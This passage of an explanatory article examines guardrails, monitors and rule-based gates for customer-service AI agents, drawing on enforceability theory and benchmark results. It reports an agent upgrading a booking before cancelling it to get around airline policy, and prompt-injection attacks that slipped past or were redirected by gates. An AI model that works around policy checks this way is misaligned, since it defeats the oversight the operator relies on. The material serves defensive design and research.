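4. The agent receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as steps are completed or ruled out. Before each call, a monitor checks the rules again and blocks violations.

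In one example, the model writes a plan that looks up a booking, calculates its age and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. Dafny rejects the plan because no step checks whether the passenger has already flown.

Soteria has two modes. In the strict mode, the agent can use only the tools that the plan allows at its current step. In the guided mode, the agent can depart from the plan as long as the monitor finds no violation. He et al. tested the guided mode, so their results don't show how well an agent works when it must follow the plan exactly.

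They used the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and a set of file and document tasks from Toolathlon. The table shows the results for two of the four models. It has only one success column for Soteria because Soteria had no violations.

| Tasks and model | Completed without guardrails | Completed without guardrails or violations | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without → with Soteria |
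|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 → $0.125 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 → $0.796 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 → $0.154 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 → $0.640 |
| Files, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 → $0.033 |
| Files, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 → $0.431 |

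All four models completed more customer-service tasks with Soteria than without it, but the two Claude models completed fewer file tasks. Opus's completion rate on the file tasks fell from 30.2% to 18.6% and the smaller Haiku 4.5's from 16.3% to 9.3%, although more than half of the file tasks they had completed without guardrails involved a violation.

The conversations cost more because the model writes a new plan at every turn. With Opus, planning also added a median of 2.7 seconds per turn, and nearly 8 seconds or more in the slowest 1% of turns.

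### Where Soteria's gains come from

Much of Opus's improvement on the retail tasks came from making the required kind of change more often. Without a plan, it did so in only 57% of the tasks that needed a change. In 23 tasks, it handed the customer to a person, in one case after looking up everything it needed for an exchange. With a plan that named the next step, it always made the required kind of change.

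Verifying the plans helped less than adding reusable plans or the monitor. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded without violations in 44% of cases with an unverified plan and 46% with a verified one. Adding the reusable plans raised this to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the four figures were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. The largest gain came from combining the monitor, which is essentially a set of gates, with a plan that told the agent what to do after a rejection.

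The comparison with gates alone is less certain. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But AgentSpec had violations in about 9% of tasks, while Soteria had none.

The scoring behind Soteria's perfect record counts violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a mistake in a rule affects both the scoring and the monitor. For example, one airline rule lets any insured passenger cancel, although the policy requires that the insurance cover the passenger's reason. If an insured passenger cancelled because she had changed her mind, the test would count this as compliant. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

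One run without guardrails shows why the order of steps matters. GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, which the researchers describe as a workaround the policy doesn't permit. The airline's cancellation gate would have allowed this if the passenger hadn't flown, because the record showed business class by the time of the cancellation call. A flow could prevent this by storing the original fare before any change, but only if whoever wrote the flow had thought of this case.

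### The cost of writing every path

Someone has to write and maintain the flows. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui, the same Salesforce executive, says companies with older decision trees had to rewrite rules across many workflows whenever they added a product line. He also warns that simply adding if/else rules to an agent can produce logic that is hard to test.

The benchmark airline's cancellation rule has a handful of conditions, but a real airline's rule would also have to cover partner flights, group bookings and vouchers. Six yes-or-no conditions allow up to 64 combinations, and ten allow up to 1,024. Writing the rules for each benchmark took He and colleagues a few hours, but those policies didn't change during the tests.

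Like the baggage gate, a faulty flow repeats the same error until someone notices. This makes the error easier to reproduce than a model's occasional mistakes, but it can also do more damage.

### When customers leave the expected path

Customers often ask for several things at once. He et al. give the example of a user who asks to cancel one reservation and look up another. At the cancellation step, Soteria's strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan allows only `Cancel-Resv`. The guided mode permits the lookup, which is harmless.

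A misread request can do more harm. Suppose a business-class passenger who wants to move her Friday flight to Saturday writes, "I can't make Friday's flight, can you sort it out?" The model that picks the subagent sends her to the cancellation flow. Code verifies her identity and confirms that the policy lets business-class passengers cancel, and the agent cancels the ticket. Every check passes, but she has lost her seat and may have to pay more for the Saturday flight.

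Kharrat and van Leuken explain that the engine picks a subagent again for each new message. This lets the agent follow a change of subject, but routing errors can add up over a conversation, just as false blocks do.

Salesforce's designers reply that a company doesn't have to move every step into a fixed flow. Mui recommends asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Code should decide whether the airline has verified a customer, because that is a matter of fact, but the model can ask for her booking number in its own words. Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, similarly suggests in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) that trying to eliminate all hallucinations may reduce creativity. Salesforce also warns that too rigid a boundary between code and model produces an agent that is expensive to maintain and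 can't handle normal conversation. It recommends leaving open-ended support mainly to the model.

The designers also argue that stored state makes digressions less harmful. Mui gives the example of a home builder's agent that is helping a customer fill in a form when the customer asks about the weather in Austin. An agent that relies only on the conversation may lose track of the form, while one that stores its position in the graph can answer the question and then continue where it left off.

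This answers the objection about digressions better than the one about misread requests, because a model still routes each request. Mui says Salesforce uses small models trained for this task, which often decide in about 50 milliseconds and have "strong accuracy", but he gives no error rate.

The airline could catch some of these mistakes by asking "Cancel Friday's flight and refund your ticket, without booking a new one?" before the cancellation tool becomes available. The business-class passenger would probably notice the misunderstanding. A button would be safer than a typed answer, because code can read a click exactly, while a model would have to interpret "yes, and Saturday morning if possible".

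## What rules can guarantee in principle

Long before companies used AI agents, computer scientists had worked out why a gate can't prevent omissions like Vivint's missing surveys.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and many access controls in operating systems work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite moment. A safety property meets three conditions:

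1. Each run of the program obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

"Never cancel an ineligible ticket" meets all three conditions. "Offer the same goodwill credit to customers of every nationality" fails the first, because a conversation in which one customer gets $50 doesn't show what another customer would have got. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" fails the second, because a customer who has waited a month may still get her money tomorrow.

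A deadline turns the refund rule into a safety property. If the airline promises refunds within seven business days, a violation can be detected once the seventh day ends without a refund. But a monitor still can't enforce this rule, as Schneider points out for a similar case, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the program.

Schneider also considers a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. The monitor therefore cannot enforce the rule that payment guarantees service.

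Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so a company can write a separate monitor for each rule. A monitor for a strict rule also enforces every looser version of it. The strictest monitor, which blocks every action, enforces every safety property, but it would be useless to an airline because the agent could not do any work.

### Holding back and adding actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets two requirements for a monitor. It must be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule (no misses), and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the rule (no false blocks).

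They also describe monitors with more powers than Schneider's. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. In one of their examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts the action of showing it. If she later shows the ticket herself, the repeated action does no harm.

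These powers help only if the monitor may change or delay valid actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, for a program that can take any actions in any order, all these monitors can enforce only safety properties if they must pass on each valid action before considering the next one. They consider this requirement suitable for interactive programs, in which an action often has to return a value before the program can continue.

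An agent's tool calls often depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, the agent may need the reference number that the refund tool returns before it can write a confirmation. If the harness holds back the refund until the agent has written the confirmation, neither will happen.

A monitor can enforce more rules if something else already restricts what the program can do. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of a rule that programs must close every file or other resource before they exit. If other software has already added the closing steps at every exit, the monitor can safely let a program open a file. A fixed workflow can do the same for an agent. If a rule requires a confirmation after every payment, and code always sends one, a gate can let the payment through.

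### Actions that nobody can undo

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to AI agents, whose tool calls can have irreversible effects. In the paper's model, a gate's decision depends on both the proposed call and the history of actions.

Such a gate can enforce a refund cap. If the airline allows at most $500 per customer per day, the gate keeps a running total s for each customer and day, and blocks a refund of v dollars if

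s + v > 500

Suppose the agent proposes refunds of $300, $250 and $150 to the same customer. The gate allows the first, blocks the second because the total would reach $550, and allows the third, which brings the total to $450. The gate has to get the date from a clock that the agent can't change. Enforcing a revoked permission takes even less memory. After a customer withdraws consent to emails, the gate needs only a single yes-or-no value to block every later email.

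Ray's theorem states exactly which rules a gate can enforce soundly and transparently. For any rule P that at least one sequence of actions obeys,

a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

Good(P) is the set of finite histories that haven't broken the rule. RA[T; Π] contains every set of histories that a register automaton can recognise. A register automaton is a simple program with a fixed number of states, a few stored values, and counters such as the refund totals. T is the set of tests it can apply to these values and counters. Π is the set of yes-or-no facts it receives from outside, such as whether a ticket is eligible, and the theorem assumes that these facts are always right. For a gate written in ordinary code, the second condition is that a program with access to Π can decide whether a history is good.

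The proof has two directions. If P meets both conditions, the gate runs the recognising program and blocks exactly those calls that would turn a good history into a bad one. This catches every violation, because only such a call can break a safety property. The gate also never interferes with a sequence that obeys the rule, since that sequence contains no such calls.

For the other direction, suppose the rule P isn't a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks P even though the agent could still have complied at every point. A transparent gate has to allow each action, because the actions up to and including it could be the start of a compliant sequence. The gate therefore allows the entire sequence, which breaks P.

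Ray's example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate that blocks a payment may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation, but if the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back, and the agent may never send one. Neither replacing the payment with another action nor deciding at random solves the problem. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can be delayed.

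The airline can choose a stricter rule that a gate can enforce, such as requiring the agent to send the confirmation before it makes the payment. However, the confirmation will then be false if the payment fails. A better solution is a single tool that makes the payment and then sends the confirmation, so that the tool's code provides the guarantee. A nightly program could also find payments that lack a confirmation and send one.

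### Whether a rule can ever apply

A company might want software to check its rules before it uses them, for instance to find a rule that can never block anything. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no software can determine, for every set of rules, whether any of them will ever take effect. This is true of any language with two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero, because its rules can imitate any computer program.

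Spending caps, login requirements and revoked permissions need only totals that never go down, which the gate compares with fixed limits. Software can always check rules of this kind, although checking a large set may take a long time. This is a reason to keep a rule language simple, even if a more powerful one would be convenient.

### Rules that depend on meaning

The theorem assumes that the facts in Π are correct. This is reasonable for a fare class, but not for whether a reply breaks a rule like "do not give medical advice". Suppose a passenger asks whether she can fly ten days after an operation, and the agent drafts "Most people are fine by then." No database records whether this sentence is medical advice, so a model has to classify it, and the gate enforces that classification even when it is wrong.

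A judge of this kind typically gives each draft a score, and the gate blocks drafts that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. The error curve, which statisticians call the ROC curve, describes the best available trade-off:

roc(β) = the lowest false-block rate possible with a miss rate of at most β

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that the best method is to block the drafts whose scores are most common among violations relative to permitted drafts. No other method using the same scores gives fewer misses at the same rate of false blocks. The airline can therefore reduce misses only by accepting more false blocks or by getting better information, such as scores from a better judge.

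Ray's test on 60 labelled tool calls shows both options. The judges were Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Highest miss rate allowed | 3B judge: misses | 3B judge: false blocks | 7B judge: misses | 7B judge: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% | 6.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% | 10.0% | 3% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 9% | 11.0% | 3% |

Lowering the limit from 20% to 10% almost quadrupled the smaller judge's false blocks. The larger judge had few false blocks at any of these limits. The set is small, so the exact figures are uncertain. A larger model also isn't always a better judge. On a different test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did worse than the Qwen model with 3 billion.

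More context can also help if the judge is able to use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one call and from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions, in the other. A judge that received only the call could do no better than chance. When the judges were also told the instruction's source, the 7B model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97% of pairs, the 3B model in 56%, and a 0.5B model in 50%, counting ties as half. Ray adds that extra context can even make a particular judge worse, because the theory covers only the best possible use of the information.

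### Certifying a miss rate

If the airline can't avoid misses, it may at least want to limit them. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting the threshold from known violations.

1. Employees collect n drafts that break the rule, for example by giving medical advice.
2. The judge scores each of them.
3. For a highest acceptable miss rate δ, the company multiplies n + 1 by δ and rounds down to get a whole number k.
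4. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold. If k is 0, the gate blocks everything.

With 19 known violations and a limit of 5%, k is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. Suppose a new violation resembles the others. Each of the 20 is then equally likely to have the lowest score, and the gate misses the new one only if its score is below all the rest. The chance of this is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. With 18 known violations, the bound would be 1 in 19, or about 5.3%, so the method could meet the limit only by blocking everything.

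The 5% is an average over all the sets of violations that the company might have collected, so a particular set can give a threshold that misses more. If the airline draws its 19 examples independently, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is about 14% (0.9^19).

The method also assumes that the known violations are exchangeable with future ones, as if someone had shuffled them together and picked the known ones at random. This assumption can fail if employees invented the examples, which may be easier to recognise than real violations. It can also fail if the airline switches to a new agent model that gives medical advice in a different style. The method also requires that the labels are correct and that the judge stays the same after calibration.

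A limit for a whole conversation needs more data. To keep the chance of any miss in ten replies to 5%, the simplest approach allows a 0.5% chance per reply, which requires 199 known violations. The company can avoid this by calibrating on complete conversations, but those conversations must be exchangeable with future ones.

Conformal calibration puts no limit on false blocks. Ray tested it on 97 ordinary requests and 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle tasks such as email, banking and travel. Only half of the harmful instructions, at most 18, were available for calibration. That was too few for a 5% limit on misses, so all 23 judges blocked everything at that setting. At 10%, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The judges saw each instruction without the surrounding conversation,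 so they might do better in practice. Even so, a company should ask for the false-block rate when a vendor offers a certified miss rate.

### Blocking changes what happens next

If the airline runs last month's logs through a new gate and finds that it would have blocked 200 forbidden cancellations, it still can't conclude that the gate will prevent 200 refunds next month. The logs were recorded without the gate, so they don't show how the agent and the customer would react to a block. The agent may look for another way to cancel the ticket, such as upgrading it to business class first. The customer may rephrase her request or start a new conversation.

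Ray proves that, without further assumptions, no analysis of such logs can solve this problem. His proof compares two imaginary agents that each propose up to two actions. With numbers added for illustration, it works like this:

- For both agents, 20% of first actions are violations, and the judge gives every action the same score.
- If the first action runs, the second is always harmless. The two agents therefore produce identical logs when there is no gate.
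- If a gate blocks the first action, agent A proposes something harmless, but agent B's next proposal is a violation half the time.

A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first action in every conversation, and with agent B it also has to block the second. It wrongly blocks an average of 0.8 permitted actions per conversation with agent A and 1.3 with agent B, but the company can't tell from the logs which agent it has.

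The same feedback can make it useful for a gate to remember earlier scores. In another of Ray's models, a blocked agent gets one more try. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked risky and 2% of the time if it didn't, but it gets the same score either way. When at most 5% of conversations were allowed to contain a violation, a gate that remembered the first score blocked an average of 0.55 permitted actions per conversation, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and the step number.

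### Ray's reruns with a live gate

To measure these reactions, Ray ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate. The tasks included malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent read. Each row of the table covers 949 runs.

| Judge in the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high threshold | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
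| Qwen2.5-3B, lower threshold | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3B gate stopped most attacks by blocking most tool calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate's reduction in attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the results pair by pair. The 3B gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. For the 7B gate, the figures were 29 and 22. He concludes that blocking an action can lead the agent to take other steps that allow a different attack to succeed.

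Some of these new attacks may have other causes. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in these tasks in the first experiment and 38 in the repeat, so results varied even when nothing had changed. The 22 attacks with the 7B gate are therefore weak evidence of how often blocking causes harm. The agent was also small and completed only a quarter of its tasks, so a current model might react differently to a block. This comparison is still a better method for the airline than replaying logs, because the agent can respond to the gate. Reddy and colleagues' airline results have the same advantage.

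### Rules about the whole history

Some violations involve several calls that are each harmless on their own. Suppose a customer with two refundable bookings confirms that she wants to cancel Friday's flight, but the agent cancels Sunday's. A gate that checks only whether the booking is refundable allows this, and so does one that checks only whether the customer has confirmed something.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, present a monitor for such rules. In their notation, the airline's rule would be

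□(cancel(x) ⇒ ◇⁻confirmed(x))

The square means "always" and the diamond with a minus sign means "at some earlier point". Because x stands for the same booking in both places, a confirmation for Friday's flight doesn't permit cancelling Sunday's. VIGIL checks each call in four steps.

1. It converts the agent's earlier tool calls into a list of events with named values, such as "customer confirmed booking A".
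2. It applies the general rule to the bookings and other objects in this list.
3. A solver determines whether the proposed call would break the rule.
4. If so, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the events that caused the conflict.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs of agents that used skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. It detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. As with Automated Reasoning checks, the errors probably come from the translation into logic. In 216 further runs with published skills from several companies, VIGIL found 34 confirmed violations. One exposed a defect in NVIDIA's instructions, which the maintainer acknowledged.

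An ordinary gate could also enforce the cancellation rule if it stored the customer's confirmations. VIGIL's advantage is that a company can state the rule once, in general terms, without writing code to track each object. But VIGIL is still subject to the limit in Ray's theorem. If a rule requires a later step, such as a confirmation after a payment, VIGIL reports a missing step only after the run ends. It also assumes a complete record of the agent's actions, so it can't detect what happens inside a script that the agent runs.

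### Adding up uncertain facts

VIGIL treats each event as certain, but many facts come from classifiers that give only a probability. A gate usually compares each probability with a threshold and then treats the fact as true or false. This can hide a risk that builds up over several messages.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent may not send confidential company information to an outside service. One message contains unreleased revenue figures under a project's code name, and another asks for a press release based on them. A classifier gives the first a 45% chance of containing protected information and the second a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, both pass. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message is protected is

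1 − (0.55 × 0.75) ≈ 59%

The messages belong to the same conversation, so they probably aren't independent. If we assume nothing about how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the upper end, 70%, and block the call if it exceeds the company's limit for the whole action.

For longer chains of actions, the exact upper limit on the risk takes too long to compute, so the method calculates an approximation that may be too high but is never too low. If the approximation is within the company's limit, the true risk is too, provided that the probabilities used in the calculation are right. A company can estimate the failure rate of a tool that removes personal data, for example, by testing it on labelled cases. If the tool makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This figure holds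 in use only if the test cases resemble real ones.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods, but they tested their method mainly on command-line agents. Customer conversations could be harder. If each of 20 messages has a 3% chance of containing health information, the chance that the conversation contains any could be as high as 60%. An airline's rule that blocks sharing above 50% would stop its agent from forwarding the conversation to a hotel, even if no message contained health information.

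## Why rules fail in open-ended conversation

The airline can write its cancellation rule in six lines of code because it knows in advance which facts matter. But customers also ask for things that nobody considered when writing the policy, or that depend on how a word is interpreted, which can't be determined from any record. Earlier rule-based software had the same weakness.

### Expert systems and scripted chatbots

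Expert systems, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first from the diarrhoea, which MYCIN had no rule for treating. A doctor would know to treat it, but nothing in the program indicated that its advice was incomplete.

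Scripted chatbots had a similar problem with wording. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT presented in 1966, looked for keywords in a message and rearranged the user's words into a reply. If it found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "Please go on". According to Mui, unexpected phrasing also broke the decision trees of later commercial chatbots.

Language models handle unexpected wording much better than scripted chatbots did, but the rules around them still cover only the cases that someone thought of. Failures have also become harder to notice. Customers could tell when a request fell outside a chatbot's script because the reply was useless, but an agent still writes a fluent answer or calls a tool when no rule covers the situation.

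### Gaps, vague words and conflicting rules

Suppose a musician has booked one seat for herself and one for her cello. She writes, "The concert's off but I'm still travelling. Can you cancel just the cello?" The agent answers, "Of course, I've removed it and you'll get $180 back."

The airline's policy has rules for baggage and forbids changing the number of passengers, but nobody has decided which applies to a cello in a seat. The outcome therefore depends on how the booking system stores the cello. The gate rejects the change if the cello is stored as a passenger, but may allow it if the cello is stored as baggage. The harness could send unfamiliar requests to an employee, but a model would have to recognise them, and this one looks much like an ordinary cancellation.

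Other rules cover the case but are too vague to determine what the agent should do. Suppose the policy allows "reasonable compensation" for long delays. One passenger writes, "We landed five hours late and I had to buy dinner for three children," and the agent offers $60. Another on the same flight writes, "We landed five hours late and I missed my sister's wedding," and the agent offers $400. Both offers may be reasonable, but code can't check them because "reasonable" doesn't specify an amount.

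The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the same point about rules for people. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. The airline could replace "reasonable" with a table of amounts for each hour of delay, but then the wedding guest would get the same as everyone else who was delayed as long. It could also let the model choose any amount up to $100 and have an employee decide on anything higher. The rule would still be vague, but the model would apply it only to amounts that the airline can afford to get wrong.

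Two clear rules can also conflict. Suppose the airline promises to rebook passengers at once when it cancels a flight, but forbids any change to a booking until the customer enters a code sent to her phone. A passenger writes from the airport, "You cancelled my flight and someone's stolen my phone. The next one leaves in two hours." The agent follows the second rule and asks for the code, which she can't receive without her phone.

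The ban overrides the other rule here because a gate can block a rebooking but can't make one happen. Giving bans priority over permissions, as Cedar does, would have the same result. A solver that checks for contradictions might also miss this one, since the two rules conflict only for passengers who can't receive a text. Someone has to think of those passengers and add another way to identify them, such as a passport check at the airline's desk.

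### Errors spread over several messages

A passenger asks an AI agent whether her travel insurance covers illness, and the agent says yes. She asks whether a bad cough counts as an illness, and the agent says it can. She writes, "Great, then I'll skip the flight and claim it back," and the agent replies, "Sounds good, I hope you feel better soon."

Each of the three replies is defensible by itself, but together they tell her that the insurance will pay, which nobody has confirmed. An output check that reads only the latest draft would probably pass them all. A judge that reads the whole conversation could catch the problem, but it has to process more text at every turn. A running total is enough for a rule that only limits an amount.

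An agent can make a commitment without calling a tool. A passenger asks, "If I miss my connection tomorrow, will you pay for a hotel?" and the agent replies, "Don't worry, we'll cover it." A gate on tool calls has nothing to examine, but the passenger may now book a hotel. An output check would have to recognise "we'll cover it" as a promise of money. If the check misses the promise and the harness doesn't store it, an agent that talks to her the next day may deny that anyone made it.

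Customers also rephrase requests after a refusal. The agent tells the customer with the three-day-old ticket that she can't have her $210 back. She writes, "Then just give me credit instead," and the agent issues $200, the most the monthly cap on goodwill credit allows. The cancellation gate and the cap both work as designed, but she has recovered nearly the full price of a non-refundable ticket. To prevent this, the airline needs a rule that limits the total value it gives back for a booking, whichever tool the agent uses.

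If a model checks each request, the chance of at least one miss grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of a false block grows over many turns. At a miss rate of 5%, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one miss. A gate that reads the booking record gives the same answer every time. Some users also rephrase requests deliberately to get around a rule, which is another reason to base checks on records where possible.

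The harness can't ignore repeated requests, because many customers have a good reason to try again. For example, a passenger may have forgotten to mention that the airline cancelled her flight.

### Blocks that lead nowhere

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and mentions that her flight was cancelled, but the airline's flight-status system is down. The guardrail treats the missing status as "not cancelled" and rejects the refund. The agent writes, "I'm sorry, this ticket isn't eligible." She replies, "I'm standing in front of the board and it says cancelled." The agent calls the refund tool again, gets the same rejection and apologises again.

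The gate's explanation doesn't help here, because the agent has no tool to supply the missing fact. Code can at least detect the loop by counting identical rejections and hand the conversation to an employee after the second one.

Hindustan Times' *‘AI won’: Man says chatbot kept him waiting 20 minutes* describes a customer who got stuck with a chatbot in 2026. Swapnil Gupta wrote on LinkedIn that he received the wrong order and spent 20 minutes trying to get ₹820 back, while the chatbot sent replies such as "I understand your concern". He found no way to reach a person. The newspaper didn't verify his account. If it is accurate, an output check for policy violations would have passed those replies, because they contained no promises or false statements. A sensor that measured how long the customer had gone without progress could have triggered a handover to a person.

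In California, companies will soon have a legal reason to add such a sensor. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Each of these failures suggests a further rule, and the airline could keep adding them. An argument from cybernetics, the study of control systems, implies that it would never finish. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his model, a regulator answers each disturbance with a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each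 disturbance. Then, however well the regulator chooses,

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the regulator can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than 4. It needs 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

In customer service, the disturbances are the customers' messages. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^150 sequences of 50 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones far outnumber the rules any company could write. By this argument, a finite set of rules can't control an open conversation.

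This conclusion assumes that the same response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. That is roughly true of replies. "You can cancel within 24 hours" helps a customer who asks about cancelling but not one who asks about her cello. The assumption fails for a gate, because rejecting a cancellation leaves the booking unchanged whatever the customer wrote. A gate with only two responses, allow and reject, can therefore prevent ineligible tickets from being cancelled in any number of conversations.

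The gate also handles far less varied input than the agent does. Customers can phrase a request in many ways, but the gate receives a tool call with a booking number and looks up a few facts.

This supports the common reply that rules need only limit the few actions that matter. To find those actions, Sivasamy advises companies to list everything their agent could do and sort the list by risk.

The reply works for preventing forbidden actions, but not for making sure customers get what they need. That requires what Ashby called variety, which the rules lack and the model provides. This is the main reason to use a model.

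Promises are also actions that matter, and they can be worded in countless ways. The airline could reduce this variety by having the agent make every offer through a tool, say `offer_compensation`, which checks the amount and inserts a standard sentence into the reply. But the agent could still write "we'll cover it" without using the tool, so the airline would also need an output check.

### What models lose over several turns

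If the model has to handle the variety, it matters how well it copes with a long conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving arithmetic problems and calling tools. The researchers broke each instruction into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and gives the other details in later messages.

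A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave the correct answer or the pieces ran out. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived over several turns. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original scores, so splitting up the instructions caused little of the loss. The table shows the success rates for calling tools, the task most like a service agent's work.

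| Model | Full instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

The models could still do the tasks, but not consistently. Laban and colleagues measured each model's ability by its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, good and bad runs were about 50 points apart.

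Lowering a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, didn't solve this. When GPT-4o received the full instruction, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points. When the information arrived over several turns, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8.

Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, filling in missing details with guesses, and then rely too much on those first answers. The models also give more weight to the first and last turns than to those in between. At the airline, a correction in the middle of a long conversation could therefore have too little effect, which is a reason to store it outside the model.

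Repeating the information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it received the pieces one by one, 65.3% when each message also repeated the earlier pieces, and 76.6% when a final message repeated everything. But it scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. Having that conversation in the context therefore seems to lower the score, probably because it contains the model's own wrong answers. For an important decision, a harness might do better to give the model a fresh context containing only the rule and the facts collected so far.

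These tests show that agents can lose track of what a customer has told them, which matters for any rule that depends on that information. They don't show how often an agent forgets a refund rule, because they used simulated users and involved no company policy. The researchers think real conversations may be harder, because their simulated users always eventually supplied all the necessary information.

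Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that unreliable models cause the drop. They attribute it to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and they report a method that significantly reduces the drop in a range of models. Under either explanation, it makes sense for an agent to ask a question before acting on an incomplete request.

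Other tests from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted, but their figures are easy to misread. The better evidence in *ToolTurns* is that models did worse on follow-up requests than on opening ones. The best agent's drop from 69.6% of single requests to 39.8% of whole dialogues is weaker evidence of forgetting, because each dialogue had three requests and independent failures alone would have lowered the figure to about 34% (0.696³).

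### Moffatt v. Air Canada

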